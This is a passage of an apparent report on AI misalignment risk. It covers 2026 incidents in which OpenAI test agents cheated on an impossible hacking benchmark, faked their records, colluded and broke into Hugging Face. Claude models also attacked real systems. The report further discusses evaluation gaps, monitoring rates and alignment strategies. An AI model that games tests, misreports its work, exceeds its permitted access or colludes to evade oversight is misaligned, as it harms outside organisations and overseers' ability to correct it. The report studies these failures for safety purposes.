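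Even an agent with only a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, assuming the opportunities are independent and the rate in ordinary work is the same as in the test. Most of these cases would be trivial. But an agent that builds training tasks for its successor may cheat in a way that makes a bad task look good, and a small fault could then pass to the next generation.

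OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when OpenAI finds a way a model fails, it often turns the failure into a permanent test that it runs on later generations. This is a sensible way to notice when an old fault returns, but it works less well as models improve, because a situation that seemed real to one generation may look clearly artificial to the next. The scores still have some use, since in a recent OpenAI study the models that did better on a test also tended to do better in real use. Some models respected warnings more often in real use than under test, which is the reverse of what people usually fear.

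Tests for known faults also can't show how many unknown ones get through. To estimate that, a company would have to plant faults in some of its models and see how many its staff found with their tools when they weren't told where to look. Hacker Opus is close to such a trial, because its makers knew it was misaligned. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests did not distinguish it from the models Anthropic releases.

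## What do the incidents so far show?

Hacker Opus was an experiment, but in 2026 models at several companies misbehaved without anyone planning it, and some broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents are the best evidence so far of how misaligned models act outside an experiment. None was a catastrophe, and people disagree about why.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agent must retrieve a "flag", a secret string of characters that proves it got in. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no contact with the internet or the other agents.

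OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and unintentionally gave many of them an impossible task. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents that got stuck looked for another way to pass. They could all install software from a shared internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there.

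Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board.

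The agents organised themselves quickly. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others set up personal mailboxes and a system of vetoes, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began signing important messages cryptographically. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others.

The attack grew out of these joint projects. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. Early the next day the same agent obtained internal files from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own commands on the servers. About 700 agents joined in. They ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which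 achieved nothing.

About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. Carlsmith left open whether many copies of a misaligned model would act as one opponent or as many. The copies in this attack had separate tasks and were not told to cooperate, but they did so, sometimes to their own disadvantage. OpenAI had rewarded teamwork in training, so other models might not cooperate this way.

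### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, according to a summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI agrees and thinks the agents were looking for solutions.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about a grader they expected to check their work. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected the grader to go through their records and reject any flag they had got in the wrong way. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, though the investigators had little time to check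 these counts. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators found that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, although Fortune reported that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent noted this, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

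The agents also tried hard to falsify their own records so that the grader they imagined would pass them. About 7% of the records contained faked commands, all small tests. The investigators saw little sign of plans to deceive people, although a few agents wrote harmless-sounding descriptions for malicious changes to Hugging Face's files.

The finding about deception has a weakness. Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

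OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training. In one training task an agent had to change the time shown on a social media post, but the website had no button for this. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs for the research model. The training method therefore seems enough to explain the fault, without a misaligned predecessor.

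### Two months of warnings

The July attack was the end of a series of incidents. The table follows OpenAI's own chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get round missing files and internet blocks, and began leaving one another notes | It reports no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | At around the same time, an internal team noticed internet access and message-board activity |
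| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software store | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff took it offline, closed the holes they had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

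The repairs in early July closed particular holes but did not change the agents' behaviour. Within a day of the restart, agents had found another way onto the internet. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board around 26 May, and the staff who handled the 27 June alert also found one. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or see why it mattered.

This complicates any attempt to measure a repair rate. Staff detected something wrong and fixed something, so a count of repairs might have scored that as a success even though the misalignment was still there.

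### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped, including all eleven that had done the most to coordinate the attack. The investigators don't know why, but they think some outside process probably killed the agents, since so many are unlikely to have run out of computing budget at once. The remaining agents kept going until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

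On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any OpenAI data.

Two days later, an alert about a different internal model finally exposed the agents. Agents running on that model had found keys and code left behind by the earlier agents and used them to take over the software store again. They then got into OpenAI's cloud systems. One model's misbehaviour had made another's easier without influencing it through training data.

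OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. By 23 July it had shut down work involving the research model's family, but it found one more version to shut down on 29 July. It also stopped work on models derived from the research model, so the fault may already have been passed on to other models. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the model would have influenced OpenAI's products, for example by writing their training data.

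Hugging Face was able to repair most of the damage. SecurityBrief UK reported that the company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

It could not make what the agents had copied secret again. They had taken private code and data, put some of the data in public areas of Hugging Face's own site, and sent results through public text-sharing services. As with any leak, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. So the attack did literally irreversible harm, though the harm was tiny compared with those this report is about.

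### Claude's break-ins and the Medicare portal

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people could have downloaded it.

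Some models attacked real computers because people had told them the computers were simulated. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. These cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than the Hugging Face attack, because the models may simply have made a mistake, whereas many agents in that attack recognised that they were going beyond their task.

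In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australian officials had no chance to respond for three months, so their response doesn't explain why the effects were minor.

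The table compares the incidents with the four conditions for irreversible harm. The last column is partly a judgement, because nobody has rerun the events with one factor changed.

| Incident | Was the system misaligned? | Could it do lasting damage? | Did it act, or pass the fault on? | Did people correct it in time? | What kept the harm small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | It copied private data and left tools that another model used | Not in time to prevent the break-in | A narrow aim, many failed attempts, an unexplained stop and Hugging Face's defenders |
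| Claude's four break-ins | Yes, in Anthropic's judgement | Yes, on a small scale | It acted | Not in time to prevent the break-ins | Probably narrow tasks and luck, since the barrier to the internet had failed |
| Medicare portal | Apparently | Possibly, through leaked health data | It acted | Not in time to prevent the breach | Probably a narrow aim or luck |

In every case, a misaligned system acted and people failed to stop it beforehand. The systems lacked either the ability or a reason to do lasting damage on the scale of a society. Safeguards helped limit the harm at Hugging Face, but mostly after the agents had gained access.

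### What the experiments add

Real incidents show that something can happen, but it is hard to tell from them which of a model's traits caused it, so researchers use experiments to find out. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of how well such experiments support the fear of losing control to a power-seeking AI.

Researchers drew eight properties from published accounts of how this might happen and found 19 studies that had looked for at least one of them. Three reviewers then asked whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered all of the property, and whether the results would hold outside the experiment. They rated each answer as reasonable, a reason for caution, or insufficient.

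The reviewers rated a study's evidence "speculative" if any of its scores was "insufficient". If most scores were "cautious", they rated the property "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study had found evidence against it. If most were "reasonable", they rated it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". They then combined the studies of each property and checked how stricter or more lenient scoring might change the results.

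| Property | Study assessments | Judgement | With stricter scoring | With more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
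| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Awareness of its own situation | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues called the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. No study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. In the self-preservation experiments, for example, researchers put models in invented crises and drew attention to the threat the models faced, so the models may have been role-playing. Researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly.

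The review was already missing important evidence when it appeared, because it covered studies only up to August 2025 and assessed none of the 2026 incidents. The Hugging Face attack fills part of the gap the review identified as most troubling, because the agents cheated, planned for days and attacked a real company without anyone asking them to. That makes agency and reward hacking more than weakly plausible in at least some current models.

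The attack provides less evidence about the other properties. The agents knew they were taking a test and thought at length about how OpenAI would score it, which suggests some awareness of their situation, but they were wrong about the scoring. They also showed little concern for their own survival, and several accepted an experiment that could end their run. That is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation, though a group willing to sacrifice its members can still be dangerous.

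Uuk and colleagues also assessed each property separately, and left out cases in which people gradually hand over decisions without any AI resisting them. In the Hugging Face incident, the combination of properties mattered more than any one of them. Persistence kept the agents working on impossible tasks, and cooperation let them make progress that the investigators doubt a single agent could have made.

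### Mild because the models are weak?

The incidents can seem reassuring because companies regained control, found some of the causes and could look for the same behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI reports that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they have the same software and standing instructions as its customers' models. It also thinks the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, people learned something valuable with little harm, as Marks hopes they will from non-critical tries.

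Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who has called for AI development to slow down, thinks a more capable swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage. Much of what happened at Hugging Face fits this view. Most of the agents' actions failed, and so did their attempts to erase earlier parts of their records. They often coordinated badly. For example, one agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Better agents would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

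Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed, as its best guess. But here too, it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

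If METR is right, the risk could rise just because Anthropic trains a more capable model, even if the model's alignment and the safeguards get no worse. A year without a disaster would then be weak evidence that the next year will be safe.

Sceptics can reply that being skilled enough to cause harm does not give an agent a motive to do so. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. A more capable agent might also have guessed that nobody would check how it had got its flag, and so had no reason to attack anyone. People are also quick to see scheming in machines' behaviour. Uuk and colleagues cite a warning that research on scheming AI could repeat the mistakes of the 1970s, when scientists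 read too much into apes' use of language.

This reply works better against the view that the agents wanted to cause a disaster than against Amodei, because a disaster might only require agents that don't care enough about side effects. On 4 July the agents were so active that they knocked out OpenAI's software store, and there is no sign that they meant to. The same carelessness inside a hospital's or power company's network could kill people, but that would be far from a catastrophe for humanity. For Amodei's claim to hold, agents would need either much greater access or a goal that leads them towards larger targets.

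Future incidents could help show whether the harm stayed small because the models were weak or because their aims were narrow. If weakness was the reason, more capable models with similar faults should do more damage each time they escape. If narrow aims were the reason, break-ins might become more frequent without becoming much worse. Companies would have to publish minor incidents as well as serious ones for anyone to tell which explanation is right.

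### Could safety measures make the first disaster worse?

If people learn from small failures, preventing them may have a drawback. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures may postpone failure until AI is powerful enough to make it much worse. Two of the three also worked on *AI Survival Stories*.

They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

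1. A safety failure will happen. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be.
3. With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Because this conclusion is so hard to believe, the philosophers present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a front door, since neither makes a later failure more destructive.

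A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a safety measure has a probability q of preventing failure altogether. If it doesn't, failure comes later and does k times as much damage. The measure reduces the expected damage only if

(1 − q) × k < 1

If waiting makes the damage four times as great, the measure must have more than a 75% chance of preventing failure for good. The philosophers assume that failure is certain, so that chance is zero and any delay that increases the damage is a mistake. Someone who thinks alignment is solvable, or that people might stop building more powerful AI in time, can reject that assumption.

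The argument is most troubling when people could recover from an early failure but not from a later one, because k is then enormous. It stops being persuasive when even the first failure would be fatal, because delay can't make extinction worse and gives people more years to live and more time to find a solution.

The philosophers give three reasons to doubt that safety will improve faster than AI becomes more dangerous. Two are close to the objections to oversight in *AI Survival Stories*: safety depends on fallible people and devices, and danger will sometimes outpace it, with worse results the later this happens. The third is that preventing all harm takes precision, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, whereas causing harm does not. These reasons make it reasonable to expect a failure at some point over a long period, but they don't show that one is certain. They also assume that AI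 keeps getting more powerful, which people can partly control.

Their treatment of learning is less convincing. They imagine an opponent who says a bigger first failure would at least teach people more, and they answer that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb. But this assumes that one fall does not change how people approach the next climb, which is what the opponent disputes. They admit they have no conclusive argument against someone who expects a large enough failure to end the climbing altogether.

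They also concede that some safety measures do more than postpone a failure. These measures make it easier to move on to stronger models, but they can also limit the harm when something goes wrong. A filter that hides bad behaviour mostly postpones failure, because it lets a company go on to a stronger model without knowing what is wrong with the present one. With a monitor that reports bad behaviour and lets staff stop it, people could learn as much as they would from a small disaster, without having to go through one.

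That only works if people act on the report. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents that were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff let the test continue, and OpenAI shut the models down only after other agents had attacked a real company.

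## How do institutional failures add to the danger?

OpenAI had two months of warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not act on them in time. An institution can add to the danger from AI in this way, by failing to stop a misaligned system it is responsible for. An institution can also do lasting harm with AI when no stage of development is misaligned, for instance if a small group seizes power using AI that follows its instructions perfectly.

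Better alignment would make a runaway system less likely, but it would not restrain the people who give orders to an obedient system, and it might help them.

Safety engineers can analyse both problems together. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) treat an organisation that runs a risky process as a control system, in which somebody watches the process and acts to keep it within safe limits. Control can fail because information arrives late or an action has no effect. It can also fail when every part of the system, including the AI, behaves as its makers intended. The losses they want analysts to guard against include extinction and authoritarian rule.

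### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

Suppose a company builds an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity. If the AGI is misaligned, it may try to do so, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned, it does what its controllers want, giving them the means to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call this the AGI alignment dilemma. The controllers might take power covertly, or use the AI to manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. Either plan would depend on successful alignment, because the AI would have to follow their instructions over a long period.

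Obedient AI would free a dictator from depending on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. The dictator would still grow old, but could leave the AI to a chosen heir. The dictatorship might not be permanent, particularly if other countries had comparable AI, but people would have lost one of the main ways dictatorships have ended.

Several groups could misuse an AGI in this way. Ordinary users might find prompts that get past its safeguards, as they do with today's models. The designers could do it much more easily, because they can retrain the model or alter its internal workings directly. A government could force them to do this, and anyone who stole the weights would be in nearly the same position as the designers.

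Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends protections against insiders for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams. Companies should then be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the AI to help cause a catastrophe. This will probably require controls on staff "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if other companies don't, but it does plan to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models.

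### Does solving one problem worsen the other?

Critics can dispute either half of the dilemma. One objection is that a misaligned AI might have little use for extreme power, since seizing it has drawbacks and a moderate amount may serve most goals just as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for an AI far more capable than people, and that some goals have no natural limit. For example, an AI that wants to maximise pleasure can always use more resources, unlike one that wants to have fun tonight.

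Another objection is that an AGI might not pursue any single goal consistently, because training might instead give it competing habits that depend on the situation. Defenders of the argument answer that an AGI would almost certainly be able to plan, and that habits which survive training because they are useful could include seeking power. They concede that an AI with limited goals, or one driven by habits, might be misaligned and still pose a lower risk of takeover.

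The other half of the dilemma assumes that an aligned AI serves only some people. If developers aligned it with the interests of everyone who matters morally, it would have nobody to exploit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this in principle but have a practical worry, because the techniques that make a model serve everyone can also make it serve one person. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the 2022 paper that introduced a method in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles, acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

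An AGI might also refuse to help with a coup. If it had a firm goal of resisting misuse and abilities beyond any person's, it would probably succeed most of the time. But companies have a commercial reason to build assistants that do what customers ask. Christiano hopes that corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct its goals, will keep successive models on course, but it also lets the wrong people change those goals.

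The dilemma is a persuasive account of why control makes deliberate misuse possible, but a much weaker guide to the size of the effect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine only a few techniques, give no probabilities, and describe their conclusion as speculative. They also think the trade-off can be avoided. Slowing the race between companies, requiring outsiders to assess a model before release, and making companies liable for harm should all reduce the risk of takeover without increasing the risk of misuse. Publishing a model's weights is a harder case, because it prevents a monopoly but gives many more people the chance to do harm.

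### An invented example with two sources of risk

The balance between the two problems matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a stage has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned stage has a 5% chance of going uncorrected until it causes irreversible harm. The risk from misalignment is then 20% × 5%, or 1%. Suppose also that institutions have a 3% chance of causing such harm with AI that works as intended. The total risk is about 4%.

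| Change | Risk from misalignment | Risk from institutions alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Misalignment becomes half as likely | 0.5% | 3% | 3.5% |
| The same, but more obedient AI makes misuse likelier | 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Half as many misaligned stages go uncorrected | 0.5% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Institutions become half as likely to cause harm by themselves | 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
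| Better institutions achieve both of the last two changes | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2% |

Halving the chance of misalignment takes only half a percentage point off the total risk. If the same work made misuse even slightly more likely, it could leave people worse off. Better institutions can reduce both risks at once.

The conclusion would reverse if half of all misaligned stages went uncorrected. The risk from misalignment would then be 10% and the total risk about 13%. Halving misalignment would reduce the total to about 8%, so alignment research would be the more urgent task. The conclusion therefore depends on how often organisations fail to correct a misaligned model, and there are several reasons to think they would fail more than 5% of the time.

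### Accidents that come from the system as a whole

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have disasters no matter how hard people try to prevent them. He was responding partly to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there stuck open, but a control room light suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling.

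Perrow expected such accidents in systems whose parts interact in ways too complex for operators to follow and are so tightly coupled that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI in 2018. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises his argument that AI systems are hard to understand and interact very quickly, while their designers are racing one another and have objectives besides safety. Possible remedies include making AI easier to interpret, keeping it out of essential services and limiting its speed or independence.

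Reorganising a system may only replace one problem with another. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that decentralisation loosens the coupling between parts but makes the whole more complex, and that centralisation does the reverse. For example, a single national AI project might be easier to understand than ten competing companies, but a fault in it could spread everywhere. It would also give whoever ran it a monopoly, which is the position from which seizing power is easiest.

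According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow attributed the chemical leak at Bhopal, the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl accident to serious management failures. He did not consider them normal accidents, which the technology itself makes inevitable. The distinction matters for AI because a better-run company could avoid a management failure, but if a system makes disasters inevitable, the only sure protection is to build a different system or none.

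In the attack on Hugging Face, several features of the test and the training combined in a way that nobody had planned. Warnings also failed to reach the leaders who needed them, which is a familiar kind of management failure.

Some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few catastrophes. Air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers are the usual examples. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that wherever an AI error could be catastrophic, the AI and the people using it must together reach this standard. AI companies will find this hard because they replace their most important equipment every few months, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew can practise for years with equipment that stays much the same.

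AI companies may also be pursuing the wrong goal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that many approaches to AI safety confuse making a system safe with making it work better. The two can conflict. For example, persistence makes an agent more useful, but it also kept OpenAI's agents working on tasks they could not complete honestly.

### Safeguards that fail together

Companies usually use several safeguards, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. Safety researchers often compare these safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

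In another invented example, a company has three barriers: an automated monitor, an employee who reviews its findings, and a committee that approves releases. Each misses 10% of serious faults. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of these faults get past all three. If they always miss the same faults, 10% get through, and two of the barriers add no protection. This could easily happen if the reviewer and the committee both relied on the monitor's summary.

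Even a small overlap in what the barriers miss lets many more faults through. Suppose that one fault in every hundred gets past all three barriers, and that the barriers fail independently on the rest. Each barrier still misses 10% of faults overall, so its own record looks the same as before. But about 1.1% of faults now get past all three, roughly ten times as many as if the barriers were fully independent. Adding a fourth barrier that misses the same one in a hundred would only reduce this to about 1%.

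Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far the main alignment techniques share their weaknesses. They compared seven techniques:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written rules.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
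- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easy parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.

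The paper then considers seven conditions under which a technique might fail. For iterated amplification, the summary table lists no problems with deception or collusion, but the text says the technique may be prone to both, so these appear as unclear below.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
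| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
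| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| A model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training | All except Scientist AI | None |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those weaknesses but would probably require a lot of money or substantially reduce a model's performance. A company racing its competitors therefore has a reason to combine the techniques that are most likely to fail together. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue the expensive ones.

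They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two methods share only the last weakness on the list. But they know of no leading general-purpose model that uses debate, and debate may not work in practice.

Their analysis is theoretical and, as they say, exploratory. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition will not necessarily fail at the same time, and nobody has measured how often they do. The analysis also leaves out safety tests and monitoring of deployed models, which could catch faults that all seven techniques miss. Whether monitoring catches them depends on who or what is doing it.

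### How much do people still check?

AI agents produce far more work than people can read, so companies use other AI systems to watch them and pass suspicious cases to staff. Pistillo and colleagues used the companies' voluntary reports to work out how much reaches a person. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions did. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in a thousand, and people review about 50 of those. This implies people read at most about one transcript in a million on the company's most-used internal platform.

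The figures are less alarming if the monitors are good. Bank staff do not inspect every card payment either. The most important number is how many serious faults get past both the monitor and the human reviewer, and no company has published it. Apollo Research has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in agents' records, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. US airports test security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays.

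Using AI to watch AI can also create the kind of overlap that makes several barriers little better than one, because a monitor may share the blind spots of the agents it watches or even collude with them. Human reviewers, meanwhile, may be overwhelmed when they are most needed. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish. A company would surely assign more people in an emergency, but it might not be able to train them fast enough.

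Senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committee members make the decisions that are still left to people, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic is considering a rule that would require people to approve certain decisions as AI takes over more of the research, but it has not said which ones.

Human approval is a weak safeguard if people accept an AI's recommendations without question. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, but the figure is still high for people who were supposed to be deciding for themselves. Companies could check for uncritical approval by planting bad proposals among the good ones and counting how many their staff reject.

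Careful review slows down developers who are racing each other. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for a person to respond. As AI takes over the rest of the work, human steps account for a growing share of the delay, and developers become more tempted to remove them.

### When companies hold back, and when they don't

Companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. In September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, since it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said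 it also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

The timing may have made the decision easier. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* mentions that Amodei had called earlier that month for companies to slow down so that safety measures could keep pace, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed the idea. OpenAI was also still dealing with the aftermath of the summer's break-ins.

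The decision also covered only the public launch. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, including the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Cancelling a launch does not address the risk from such models. OpenAI's process also doesn't guarantee the same result next time. Under the *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, who are overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice.

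Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the new version of the policy in February.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

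- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models would help someone make a biological weapon, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.
- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND study had found that one such standard, protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

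These reasons rest on an argument that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

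The argument has some force, because a pause by one company would not stop a rival from building a dangerous model. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Critics also feel misled. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change, admits that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replied that Anthropic's employees had said more than a dozen times that the company was bound to do so.

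Anthropic did keep some commitments to delay. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will wait until it can too. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement at the time.

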